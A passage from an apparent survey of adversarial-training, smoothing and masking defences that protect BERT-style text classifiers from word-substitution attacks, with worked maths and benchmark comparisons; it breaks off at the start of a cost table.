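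### Shifting embeddings by gradient steps

Embeddings can move by any amount, so a defender can search for harmful shifts with gradients and needs no synonym list. Let $\delta$ contain one shift vector for every word, and let $g(\delta)$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to those shifts. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the update

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\!\left(\delta_t + \alpha\,\frac{g(\delta_t)}{\|g(\delta_t)\|}\right).$$

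Each step has length $\alpha$ and points in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If the total shift is longer than $\epsilon$, the projection $\Pi$ shortens it to $\epsilon$. After the last step, PGD updates the network's weights to lower the loss at the shifted embeddings.

Take a text of one word with the two-dimensional embedding (0.50, 0.20), and suppose the gradient there is (3, −4). Its length is 5, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ the step is

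$$0.1 \times \frac{(3,\,-4)}{5} = (0.06,\,-0.08).$$

The embedding moves to (0.56, 0.12), and the loss rises by about 3 × 0.06 + 4 × 0.08 = 0.5. With a limit of $\epsilon = 0.05$, the projection halves the shift to (0.03, −0.04), and the loss rises by about 0.25.

If the next gradient is (4, −3) in both cases, it adds a step of (0.08, −0.06). Without the limit, the total shift becomes (0.14, −0.14), with a length of 0.20. With the limit, the sum (0.11, −0.10) shrinks to about (0.037, −0.034), whose length is again 0.05. Once a shift reaches the limit, further steps can change its direction but not make it longer.

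With $K$ steps, PGD needs $K$ backward passes through the network to find the shift and one more to update the weights. A backward pass can provide gradients for the weights as well as the embeddings, so FreeLB averages the weight gradients from all the steps instead of using only those from the last. In Ivgi and Berant's comparison, FreeLB raised accuracy on IMDB from 41.2% to 62.5% and took 1.8 times as long as ordinary training. Training on eight random versions of each text gave slightly lower accuracy and took more than four times as long as FreeLB.

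TAVAT adds a separate limit on how far each word can move. PGD's single limit covers the whole text, so nearly all of the shift can go to one word. If the shift instead spreads evenly over a 208-word review, each word moves by only $\epsilon/\sqrt{208}$, or 7% of the limit. The per-word limit made little difference in tests by Li and colleagues on AG News, where TAVAT had 31.0% accuracy under TextFooler and 45.0% under BERT-Attack, compared with 31.6% and 43.9% for FreeLB.

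### Removing the limit

The developers of these methods mainly wanted better accuracy on ordinary texts, and they kept the shifts small. A common value of $\epsilon$ was 0.01. Li and colleagues raised it and measured BERT's accuracy on AG News:

| Method | Limit $\epsilon$ | Clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% |
| PGD | 0.01 | 94.9% | 21.8% | 31.5% |
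| PGD | 0.1 | 95.3% | 43.6% | 45.1% |
| PGD | 1 | 95.2% | 45.2% | 45.3% |
| FreeLB | 0.01 | 95.4% | 30.5% | 43.6% |
| FreeLB | 0.1 | 95.5% | 36.1% | 40.0% |
| FreeLB | 1 | 94.9% | 45.8% | 42.5% |

A limit of 1 gave the same results as no limit. If the search starts near zero, $t$ steps of length $\alpha$ cannot move the embeddings farther than about $t\alpha$, so a limit above that value has no effect. The number of steps then controls the size of the shift. Li and colleagues call FreeLB without the limit FreeLB++.

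Loosening the limit more than doubled PGD's accuracy under TextFooler and also helped it against BERT-Attack. FreeLB gained 15.3 points under TextFooler, but its accuracy under BERT-Attack fell from 43.6% to 42.5%. With 1,000 test texts, a one-point difference could be chance, so this is safer to read as no improvement than as a decline. If Li and colleagues had tested only TextFooler, the larger shifts would have looked like a general improvement.

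More steps widened the gap between results under the two attacks. With 30 steps, FreeLB++ reached 51.5% under TextFooler but 41.8% under BERT-Attack. On IMDB, however, FreeLB++ with ten steps reached 39.9% under BERT-Attack, compared with 21.7% for FreeLB. The dataset therefore also affects whether larger shifts help against BERT-Attack, and the experiments do not explain why.

Beyond a certain point, longer shifts also reduce accuracy. On AG News, clean accuracy peaked at five steps, while accuracy under attack peaked at 30 steps for FreeLB++ and ten for PGD without a limit. Li and colleagues suggest that larger shifts at first expose the network to stronger attacks but eventually produce inputs too unlike the original text.

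Many small steps may be unnecessary. Yang, Liu and He (2024), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, compared shifts from one step and from several on 1,000 IMDB reviews. The two had the same sign in over 90% of coordinates, whereas about half would match by chance. This fits the limit experiment, because if successive steps point in nearly the same direction, they mainly lengthen the shift, and one long step can do the same.

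Yang and colleagues' method, FAT, takes one step per text in each epoch. It starts from a random shift whose signs match those found for the same text in the previous epoch, because 77% to 97% of the signs stay the same between epochs. FAT needs two backward passes per text, compared with 11 for PGD with ten steps. They report that FAT beat the other defences in their tests on three datasets.

### Training on the region between synonyms

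A gradient step can move an embedding in any direction, including directions in which no synonym lies. Region-based training instead keeps the search among the synonyms. If $e_1, \dots, e_n$ are the embeddings of a word and its listed synonyms, the region is their convex hull, the set of all weighted averages

$$\lambda_1 e_1 + \dots + \lambda_n e_n, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1.$$

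For three words, the hull is a triangle. Suppose the embeddings are "clever" (1, 1), "smart" (3, 1) and "witty" (2, 3). The weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give the point (1.8, 1.4) inside the triangle. Putting all the weight on one word gives that word's embedding, so the hull contains every listed substitution. It also contains the points between them, which correspond to no word but allow a gradient search.

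If "sharp" is missing from the list and has the embedding (4, 2), it lies outside the hull, because every weighted average of the three listed words' embeddings has a first coordinate between 1 and 3. In a real network, an unlisted word is even less likely to fall inside. BERT's embeddings have 768 dimensions, and the hull of three embeddings is only a flat triangle in that space. So even low loss on the whole triangle doesn't guarantee low loss on "sharp".

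*Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020) introduced DNE, named after the Dirichlet distribution, which produces random non-negative weights that add up to 1. DNE combines several predictions when it classifies a text. Dong and colleagues proposed ASCC in 2021. It searches the hull for the mixture with the highest loss and trains on that mixture. If the search always found the maximum, that loss would be an upper bound on the loss for every combination of listed words. A gradient search can miss the maximum, so ASCC's training does not provide a certificate.

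Training on the hull can still help with unlisted words, because a network whose output changes little between synonyms may also be stable nearby. When the attacker and defender used separate synonym lists, DNE raised BERT's accuracy on AG News under BERT-Attack from 27.2% to 42.4%. But the list matters, since DNE's accuracy under TextFooler was 16 points higher when the attacker and defender shared one.

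### Bringing clean and altered texts together

SemRoDe, the defence of Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *SemRoDe*, also trains on texts from an existing attack, but uses them differently. It adds a penalty when the network represents clean and altered texts differently just before the final classification layer. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}}.$$

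The distance that worked best was maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If $h$ and $h'$ are the vectors of two random clean texts, and $a$ and $a'$ those of two random altered texts, then

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(h,h')] + \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(h,a)].$$

$k$ is a similarity that is 1 for identical vectors and falls toward 0 as they move apart. If altered texts form separate clusters, the last term is small and the distance is large, but the terms cancel if altered and clean texts mix fully. The method generates altered versions of 10% of the training texts once, before training.

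Formento and colleagues tested BERT on MR with the following results:

| Training | Clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | PWWS | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.0% | 13.8% | 32.6% | 21.2% | 5.8% |
| A2T | 86.8% | 13.8% | 32.6% | 18.0% | 3.8% |
| FreeLB++ | 84.2% | 16.4% | 32.4% | 26.6% | 3.8% |
| TextFooler texts, usual loss | 86.8% | 18.4% | 34.2% | 25.8% | 8.0% |
| TextFooler texts, SemRoDe | 85.8% | 39.0% | 44.6% | 37.8% | 28.6% |
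| BERT-Attack texts, SemRoDe | 85.8% | 40.0% | 46.6% | 38.2% | 29.4% |

Adding TextFooler texts to training with the usual loss gained less than five points under TextFooler, while training with the distance penalty gained 25. Training on BERT-Attack's texts protected against TextFooler as well as training on TextFooler's own texts did, which suggests the network learned something more general than a list of replacements.

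A2T and FreeLB++ gave little protection on MR. For A2T, this is consistent with its earlier weak transfer on the same dataset. FreeLB++ did much better on AG News, though Formento and colleagues also used looser similarity rules than Li and colleagues.

SemRoDe's penalty compares all clean texts with all altered texts and ignores their labels, so it could move altered positive reviews toward clean negative ones, a weakness that Formento and colleagues acknowledge. The usual classification loss on clean texts does not directly prevent this. The attacks in the table were not designed to defeat SemRoDe, so the scores may not hold against one that is.

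### Balancing clean and robust accuracy

Training on altered inputs doesn't always reduce clean accuracy. In Li and colleagues' tests on AG News, PGD without a limit raised it from 94.5% to 95.2%. But in a September 2025 paper, *Adaptive Adversarial Training for Balancing Model Robustness and Standard Performance*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues found a clear trade-off on SST-2. As they increased PGD's step size, accuracy under attack rose and clean accuracy fell, until training failed to converge.

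Their explanation starts from one gradient step. If a step is $\delta_t = \alpha g_t$, without the usual rescaling of the gradient, it raises the loss by about $g_t \cdot \delta_t = \|\delta_t\|^2/\alpha$. Adding up $k$ steps gives

$$L(x + \delta_1 + \dots + \delta_k) \approx L(x) + \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{t=1}^{k}\|\delta_t\|^2.$$

PGD's loss is therefore the clean loss plus a term that grows with the shifts. FreeLB averages the loss over all the steps, so later shifts appear in fewer terms and get less weight. With five steps, their weights are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which add up to 3, compared with 5 for PGD. This should make PGD more robust than FreeLB but less accurate on clean text.

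Zhu and colleagues replaced these fixed weights with weights learned during training. The table shows BERT's results on SST-2 with and without the change.

| Method | Clean, original | Clean, adaptive | TextFooler, original | TextFooler, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 89.1% | 89.0% | 13.0% | 16.1% |
| FreeLB | 92.2% | 91.6% | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| TAVAT | 91.4% | 91.5% | 11.9% | 18.5% |

Ordinary BERT had 92.3% accuracy on clean text and 8.1% under TextFooler, so PGD and FreeLB differ as expected from the formula. The adaptive weights improved robustness on SST-2 with little downside, but the benefit did not carry over to the longer texts in IMDB and AG News, where accuracy under TextFooler rose in two of six comparisons, by at most 1.5 points, and fell in the other four.

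Zhu and colleagues describe their method as controlling the clean and adversarial losses separately, but the version they train computes the loss at a single point, $x + \beta\sum_t w_t\delta_t$, where $w_t$ are the learned weights and $\beta$ is a fixed factor. The weights and the factor change the length and direction of the shift, but the clean loss has no weight of its own. The method is closer to choosing a better shift than to explicitly balancing the two losses.

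Zhu and colleagues also measured how much a defence gains from training on the attacker's substitutions. Adding TextFooler's altered texts to the training data raised adaptive PGD's accuracy under TextFooler on SST-2 from 16.1% to 52.5%. They think the extra texts expose the model to replacement words that many attacks share, so a defence trained on them has an advantage over one that shifts embeddings without using any replacement words.

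Large shifts may reduce clean accuracy because they move embeddings toward unrelated words. Formento and colleagues ran FreeLB++ for about 30 steps on a news text about Tiger Woods, then converted each shifted embedding back to the nearest word. "Already lost out on the majors" became "strong lost partners love the majors". Training on such inputs teaches the network to keep a label that the words no longer support. But they used a step size of 5 for this example, over 100 times Zhu and colleagues' 0.04, so ordinary settings may move the embeddings much less.

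Zheng, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *PlugAT*, stop the search before a shift becomes harmful. Let $\nabla L(x)$ and $\nabla L(x')$ be the gradients of the loss with respect to the weights for the clean and altered versions of a text. A training step on $x'$ changes the loss on $x$ by an amount proportional to

$$-\nabla L(x)\cdot\nabla L(x').$$

If this is positive, learning the altered version makes the model worse on the clean one, so PlugAT discards the latest step and trains on the shift before it. To save computation, it calculates the gradients only for the last layer.

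PlugAT also leaves the original BERT unchanged. It trains extra vectors, equal in size to 9.1% of BERT's parameters, that enter each layer together with the text. This raised accuracy under TextFooler from 4.9% to 20.8% on SST-2 and from 12.2% to 36.1% on IMDB. A service that already runs a BERT classifier could therefore add the defence without retraining the whole network.

### Larger models and more computation

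Most of these experiments use BERT, which has about 110 million parameters. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, based on the Pythia language models, and a second group based on Qwen2.5. Their main attack, GCG, uses gradients to choose ten word pieces and adds them to the end of the text, and none of their attacks replace words.

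Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On IMDB, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on a spam task, increasing the model's size from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters made the attack more successful.

Adversarial training helped models of every size. In each round, Howe and colleagues added 200 newly attacked texts to a pool and trained on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and the clean data. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Clean accuracy usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but more computation in total, because each round required more.

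Howe and colleagues also compared the two sides' computing costs. For a fixed model size, let $D$ be the computation spent on adversarial training and $A$ the computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate. A straight line on their logarithmic plot corresponds to

$$A = c\,D^s.$$

They found $s < 1$ for every model size on the spam task. If $s$ were 0.7, doubling the training compute would force the attacker to use only about 1.6 times as much compute, so an attacker who also doubled their compute would succeed more often. The constant $c$ rose with model size. If that trend continues, attacks might eventually need more compute than the defence, though this extrapolates beyond the models they tested.

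There is less evidence on word substitutions. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that RoBERTa-large and GPT-2-large gained more from adversarial training than smaller models did, under both TextFooler and A2T, with a small drop in clean accuracy. This fits Howe and colleagues' finding that larger models can learn well from altered texts, but it doesn't show how the balance changes when a substitution attacker searches for longer.

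Increasing model size also gives limited protection when the type of attack changes. Howe and colleagues trained models against word pieces added at the end of a text, then tested them with the pieces placed elsewhere. Larger models kept most of their robustness when the pieces appeared 90% of the way through the text, but no model of any size reliably withstood pieces placed at the beginning.

Two papers from 2026 report similar gaps in the protection adversarial training gives. In *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, adversarial training made five models more robust, though it lowered clean accuracy by about 1–2% and increased training time by 25–40%. Attacks that altered diacritics or the visual form of the text remained highly effective. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* studies models that score texts, such as those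 that rank search results. Training them with PGD or against gradient-based attacks did not reliably protect them from inserted content. Training on inserted content protected them better from it, but usually protected less against word swaps.

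## Smoothing and adversarial training under the same attacks

In three studies, undefended BERT's accuracy on AG News under BERT-Attack was 6.5%, 27.2% and 46.5%. Because these baselines differ so much, a smoothing defence from one paper cannot be ranked against an adversarially trained classifier from another. Better evidence comes from a few studies that attacked both kinds of defence under the same limits.

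### The 2021 benchmark

Li and colleagues tested 11 defences on BERT. In the table, TF, TB and BA stand for TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack. "Augmentation" means training on texts that an attack has altered, and MixADA also trains on blends of original and altered texts. SAFER and RanMASK use averaged scores instead of votes.

| Defence | AG News clean | TF | TB | BA | IMDB clean | TF | TB | BA |
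|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 23.5% | 27.2% | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| Augmentation | 94.4% | 38.6% | 43.3% | 42.9% | 91.9% | 19.0% | 16.1% | 7.4% |
| MixADA | 94.3% | 37.5% | 36.4% | 39.1% | 91.9% | 19.0% | 11.5% | 7.6% |
| PGD | 94.7% | 24.8% | 26.7% | 39.4% | 93.2% | 26.0% | 18.9% | 21.0% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 32.9% | 43.9% | 93.0% | 29.4% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
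| TAVAT | 94.8% | 31.0% | 34.2% | 45.0% | 93.0% | 28.2% | 22.8% | 19.2% |
| InfoBERT | 95.1% | 31.8% | 36.3% | 42.4% | 92.0% | 19.2% | 12.7% | 11.3% |
| DNE | 93.9% | 28.7% | 28.2% | 42.4% | 90.4% | 28.0% | 26.5% | 27.0% |
| ASCC | 92.3% | 28.2% | 37.0% | 32.7% | 87.8% | 19.4% | 14.1% | 11.0% |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 41.2% | 39.3% | 91.5% | 39.5% | 40.0% | 38.5% |
| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 45.0% | 49.5% | 92.3% | 22.0% | 18.0% | 36.0% |
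| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 55.9% | 41.8% | 93.2% | 45.3% | 42.9% | 39.9% |

On AG News, FreeLB++ ranks first under TextFooler and TextBugger but seventh under BERT-Attack, where RanMASK ranks first. Compared with undefended BERT, FreeLB++ gains 32.4 points under TextFooler and 14.6 under BERT-Attack. The two randomised smoothing methods each gain similar amounts under both attacks. RanMASK gains 18.8 points under TextFooler and 22.3 under BERT-Attack, and SAFER gains 12.7 and 12.1. On IMDB, by contrast, FreeLB++ gains about 35 points under either attack, while RanMASK gains 11.7 under TextFooler and 30.2 under BERT-Attack.

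Some of these gaps are small enough to be chance, because each accuracy under attack comes from 1,000 texts. If two defences have true accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, and each faces its own random sample of $n$ texts, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

For two defences with accuracy near 50% and $n = 1{,}000$, the standard error of the difference is 2.2 points. If sampling is the only source of error, the measured difference will be within about two standard errors (4.4 points) of the true difference in 95% of samples.

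| Comparison | Gap | 95% error | Larger than the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, TextFooler: FreeLB++ over RanMASK | 13.6 | 4.3 | Yes |
| AG News, TextFooler: RanMASK over SAFER | 6.1 | 4.2 | Yes |
| AG News, BERT-Attack: RanMASK over FreeLB++ | 7.7 | 4.4 | Yes |
| AG News, BERT-Attack: FreeLB++ over SAFER | 2.5 | 4.3 | No |
| IMDB, BERT-Attack: FreeLB++ over RanMASK | 3.9 | 4.3 | No |
| IMDB, BERT-Attack: FreeLB++ over SAFER | 1.4 | 4.3 | No |
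| IMDB, BERT-Attack: SAFER over RanMASK | 2.5 | 4.2 | No |

The change in which defence ranks first on AG News is therefore too large to attribute to the sample of texts. On IMDB under BERT-Attack, the three defences are effectively tied, and all are at least 30 points above undefended BERT.

If every defence was tested on the same 1,000 texts, the margin of error for the gap between two defences is smaller, because some texts are hard for all of them. If two defences had different outcomes on 30% of the texts, the margin would be about 3.4 points, and the 3.9-point gap on IMDB would just exceed it. This calculation leaves out variation between training runs.

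The benchmark may favour FreeLB++ slightly. Li and colleagues developed FreeLB++ themselves and used 30 search steps on AG News, the number that gave it the highest accuracy under attack in their tests. For the other defences, they used the settings from the original papers.

### A rerun with noise and masking

In *DiffuseDef*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared FreeLB++ with RSMI under the benchmark's limits. RSMI adds noise to the network's layers and masks influential words. The results are averages over five random seeds.

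| Defence | AG News clean | TF | TB | BA | IMDB clean | TF | TB | BA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 10.2% | 25.4% | 27.1% | 93.3% | 7.7% | 8.3% | 10.5% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.0% | 54.7% | 56.5% | 44.6% | 94.3% | 44.2% | 39.6% | 40.6% |
| RSMI | 94.3% | 52.6% | 56.7% | 55.4% | 90.9% | 60.0% | 54.4% | 51.1% |
| DiffuseDef on FreeLB++ | 94.8% | 84.5% | 86.0% | 84.6% | 94.4% | 82.1% | 83.0% | 84.0% |
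| DiffuseDef on RSMI | 93.8% | 82.7% | 83.3% | 84.4% | 90.2% | 80.9% | 79.8% | 79.8% |

All six of FreeLB++'s scores under attack are within 3.3 points of the 2021 figures, so that part of the benchmark replicates well. FreeLB++ is again weak under BERT-Attack. On AG News, FreeLB++ and RSMI score about the same under TextFooler and TextBugger, but RSMI leads by 10.8 points under BERT-Attack. On IMDB, RSMI leads by 10.5 to 15.8 points under all three attacks, though its clean accuracy is 3.4 points lower.

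Some of RSMI's lead may again come from noise that misleads the attacker's search. BERT-Attack averaged 2,070 queries per IMDB review against RSMI, compared with 426 against FreeLB++.

DiffuseDef itself combines the two families by adding a smoothing step to an already robust classifier. The defender freezes the trained network and adds one layer between it and the final classification step. If $h$ is the network's last hidden state for a text and $\varepsilon$ is random noise, the new layer sees

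$$h_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,h + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

and learns to predict $\varepsilon$. The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls as $t$ rises, so larger values of $t$ mean more noise. To classify a text, the system makes ten slightly noisy copies of $h$, removes the predicted noise in five steps, and averages the results. The starting noise is very small, with a standard deviation of only 0.01.

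On AG News, this raised FreeLB++'s accuracy under BERT-Attack from 44.6% to 84.6%, with almost no change in clean accuracy. But the noise changes with every query, as in AdvFooler, and the average number of queries rose from 390 to 910. It's unclear how much of the 40-point gain would remain against an attacker who expects the noise.

### The 2025 benchmark

Wang and Lin compared three adversarial training methods that shift embeddings (PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT) with methods that soften the network's outputs. They left out randomised smoothing and any method that needs a synonym list. Besides SST-2, MR and MRPC, they used SciTail, which contains pairs of sentences where one may follow from the other. They also used two sets of multiple-choice questions, SIQA on everyday social situations and CSQA on common sense.

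The next table gives BERT's accuracy under TextFooler and TextBugger, both run at TextAttack's default settings on every test text. TTSO and TTSO++ are the two temperature-based methods.

| Defence | SST-2 TF | TB | MR TF | TB | MRPC TF | TB | SciTail TF | TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6% | 28.1% | 3.9% | 22.8% | 2.3% | 3.3% | 44.5% | 32.2% |
| PGD | 8.7% | 34.3% | 12.9% | 35.5% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 50.2% | 32.7% |
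| FreeLB | 8.6% | 31.8% | 6.7% | 28.7% | 11.5% | 11.7% | 47.0% | 32.6% |
| TAVAT | 10.7% | 34.3% | 8.3% | 30.1% | 8.7% | 10.4% | 52.2% | 30.5% |
| Flooding-X | 11.6% | 30.4% | 5.4% | 27.0% | 7.5% | 7.9% | 49.6% | 35.3% |
| Label smoothing | 12.3% | 39.2% | 13.6% | 36.5% | 6.3% | 7.4% | 48.0% | 34.9% |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 15.5% | 39.4% | 11.1% | 33.8% | 6.0% | 7.8% | 50.8% | 33.4% |
| TTSO | 41.6% | 50.9% | 35.3% | 43.1% | 41.6% | 39.7% | 52.0% | 48.2% |
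| TTSO++ | 43.3% | 53.3% | 38.1% | 45.3% | 42.5% | 40.9% | 54.5% | 49.9% |

Wang and Lin repeated these tests with RoBERTa, DeBERTa and BGE-M3, a newer embedding model with 567 million parameters. Across all models and tasks, TTSO++ beat PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT in all 34 comparisons, and TTSO beat them in 32. Model size alone didn't help much. BGE-M3 is about five times as large as BERT, but without a defence both scored 6.6% under TextFooler on SST-2.

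The defences differ much less on the commonsense tests. On SIQA, RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler was 58.0% without a defence, 62.3% with TAVAT and 63.0% with TTSO++. The difference between TAVAT and TTSO++ is well within the sampling error for 1,954 questions. TextFooler made only about 16 queries per question, compared with about 90 per sentence on SST-2, so it probably had few useful substitutions to try.

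TTSO's large lead over PGD may mostly disappear once a tester recalibrates the scores. In Wang and Lin's tests of DeBERTa on MR under TextFooler, TTSO led by 42 points. In Raina and colleagues' recalibrated results, training at the same temperature led PGD by only 3.3 points, which is within the sampling error for MR's 1,066 test sentences.

Label smoothing is less exposed to this problem, so it allows a safer comparison. On the two film review datasets, it beat the best of PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT in all 16 comparisons, though sometimes by less than a point. On the paraphrase and inference pairs, it did worse than the best of the three in 12 of 16 comparisons and tied in one. So which family did better depended on the task. Tuning may have helped label smoothing, because Wang and Lin searched over five smoothing strengths but used default settings for the embedding methods.

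### Why the two benchmarks disagree

Li and colleagues concluded that adversarial training was the most effective kind of defence, while Wang and Lin found it far less effective than temperature-based training. The 2025 benchmark does not list FreeLB++, but its version of FreeLB is very similar. That version starts with a shift of at most about 0.05 and takes five steps of length 0.03, so it can move the embeddings by no more than about 0.20. Its limit of 1 on this movement therefore never takes effect, and the main remaining difference is that it takes 5 steps, while FreeLB++ used 30 on AG News.

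More steps might have raised FreeLB's scores, but probably not enough to change the ranking. Even FreeLB++ gained less than three points under TextFooler in Formento and colleagues' tests on MR. MR's short sentences and TextFooler's default rules, which are looser than the 2021 benchmark's, better explain the weak results.

The benchmarks also test different sets of defences, with only PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT in both. The 2021 benchmark did not test temperature-based training, and the 2025 benchmark did not test SAFER or RanMASK, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

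Wang and Lin left out BERT-Attack, so even if the defences rank the same under their two attacks, TextFooler and TextBugger, that ranking may not hold under BERT-Attack. TextFooler and TextBugger both rely on embedding neighbours, and in the 2021 results the same defence led on AG News under both, but not under BERT-Attack.

### A comparison table from 2026

Yang and colleagues do include BERT-Attack in their comparison of Defensive Dual Masking (DDM) with other defenses. DDM is their method of hiding rare words before a single prediction. The table below shows some of the results. FAT is the fast adversarial training method described earlier. Adv-Purification repeatedly masks parts of a text and has a language model fill them in, and MI4D inserts mask symbols at random.

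| Defence | SST-2 TF | BA | AG News TF | BA | IMDB TF | BA | MR TF | BA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6% | 5.1% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 10.3% | 5.8% | 6.5% | 8.7% |
| FreeLB++ | 42.2% | 72.0% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 45.3% | 39.9% | 10.8% | 11.2% |
| FAT | – | – | 62.3% | 48.0% | 70.8% | 55.1% | – | – |
| InfoBERT | 43.1% | 72.8% | 44.0% | 80.7% | 16.9% | 15.8% | – | – |
| Flooding-X | 34.9% | 27.7% | 42.4% | 27.4% | 40.5% | 32.3% | – | – |
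| Adv-Purification | 62.9% | 47.7% | 61.5% | 49.7% | 81.5% | 76.7% | – | – |
| RanMASK | 12.9% | 11.4% | 37.9% | 49.5% | 22.0% | 36.0% | 12.9% | 16.8% |
| RSMI | 53.5% | 45.6% | 71.7% | 67.5% | 54.8% | 60.1% | 47.6% | 39.5% |
| MI4D | 44.1% | 42.7% | 67.3% | 70.1% | 56.6% | 63.5% | 45.7% | 50.8% |
| DDM | 63.3% | 70.3% | 82.3% | 83.6% | 76.3% | 79.6% | 55.2% | 62.6% |

DDM appears to beat adversarial training by a wide margin, but most of the scores for competing methods come from other papers, whose attack settings differ. On AG News and IMDB, the figures for undefended BERT, FreeLB++ and RanMASK match the 2021 benchmark exactly. The Flooding-X figures match those of Liu and colleagues, who attacked a different baseline. On AG News under BERT-Attack, Flooding-X seems to raise undefended BERT's accuracy only from 27.2% to 27.4%, but in its original experiment it raised accuracy from 6.5%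 to 27.4%.

The same problem affects defences that scored higher elsewhere. InfoBERT's 80.7% under BERT-Attack on AG News is nearly twice the 42.4% in the 2021 benchmark and the 42.6% in the *DiffuseDef* experiments. Attacks with the same name can also differ. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes BERT-Attack as hiding each word before BERT proposes replacements, whereas the original attack leaves the word visible.

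Yang and colleagues' averages are also hard to compare, because they cover whichever attacks each earlier paper reported. On IMDB, DDM averages 80.5% over four attacks, and Adv-Purification averages 79.1% over only two. On the two attacks used against both, Adv-Purification is ahead, 79.1% to 78.0%.

Their significance markers don't settle the ranking either, because every DDM score in the table is marked as a significant improvement over the strongest rival, including its 70.3% on SST-2 under BERT-Attack, where another method scored 75.9%.

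The exception is MI4D, which Yang and colleagues ran themselves. DDM scored at least nine points higher than MI4D in all eight comparisons above. Both methods rely on mask symbols, so this comparison suggests that choosing which words to hide works better than inserting masks at random. It doesn't show whether masking works better than adversarial training.

### Large language models as classifiers

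Wang and Lin excluded generative language models because those they tried were less accurate than BERT on clean text. The eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, given no training examples, scored 89.5% on SST-2 and 76.9% on MRPC, compared with 91.5% and 84.4% for BERT. Excluding generative models was already debatable, since Wang and Lin also list GPT-3.5 at 98% on SST-2 with five examples in the prompt, and these models are now several generations old.

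Yang and colleagues tested DDM on the same version of Llama 3 and on GPT-3.5. They gave each model 1,000 training texts as examples, each with mask symbols inserted at the start. The model then had to find suspicious words in an altered text, replace them with mask symbols, and classify the result. They sampled 100 test texts from each dataset. The table shows accuracy without and with DDM.

| Dataset | Llama 3, TF | Llama 3, BA | GPT-3.5, TF | GPT-3.5, BA |
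|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 75.1% → 82.3% | 80.9% → 87.5% | 78.4% → 84.4% | 82.1% → 88.1% |
| AG News | 69.4% → 86.7% | 68.9% → 85.8% | 70.9% → 89.9% | 70.3% → 87.8% |
| IMDB | 85.5% → 89.7% | 84.3% → 90.1% | 91.4% → 92.9% | 90.5% → 94.3% |
| MR | 71.7% → 81.1% | 83.9% → 90.2% | 73.8% → 82.5% | 83.7% → 89.4% |

With 100 texts, the sampling error on a difference between two accuracies near 80% is about 11 points, and only the gains on AG News exceed it. But all 16 changes are positive, so some benefit is likely. In Yang and colleagues' full results, GPT-3.5 gains an average of 3.7 points on SST-2, 18.1 on AG News, 2.1 on IMDB and 7.2 on MR. The averages they report for the four datasets, 6.0, 6.0, 2.1 and 0.5 points, are actually its gains on SST-2 under the four attacks they used.

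The undefended models' high scores are hard to interpret because Yang and colleagues don't state which model the attacks queried when searching for substitutions. If the attacks queried BERT, the results show only that Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 withstand texts built to fool another model. Attacks that query Llama 3 or GPT-3.5 directly could be much more damaging.

*On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* gives more direct evidence about larger models. Its experiments fine-tuned classifiers for gender bias, political bias and hate speech on 600 texts each, then ran TextFooler and A2T. Averaging the published results over the three tasks gives these attack success rates:

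| Model | Parameters | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 46.5% |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 41.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 40.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 49.5% |
| Gemma | 2 billion | 55.9% |
| Phi-2 | 2.7 billion | 50.0% |

The three largest models were easier to attack than BERT. This may be partly because they were trained with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, while the smaller models had all their weights trained. Even so, the results do not support the idea that a classifier with billions of parameters withstands word substitutions without a defence.

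None of these experiments compares smoothing with adversarial training on a large language model. Yang and colleagues tested only masking, and the transfer-learning study tested only adversarial training, on smaller models.

### What the defences cost

Some defences slow down training and others slow down every prediction, so the choice between them depends on more than robustness. The next table shows training time relative to ordinary training, the number of passes through the network per prediction, and the change in clean accuracy in percentage points. Accuracy changes are for BERT on AG News and IMDB, except those for label smoothing and TTSO, which are for SST-2 and MR. A dash means the comparisons above include no timing.

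| Defence | Training time | Passes per prediction | Change in clean accuracy | Synonym list? |
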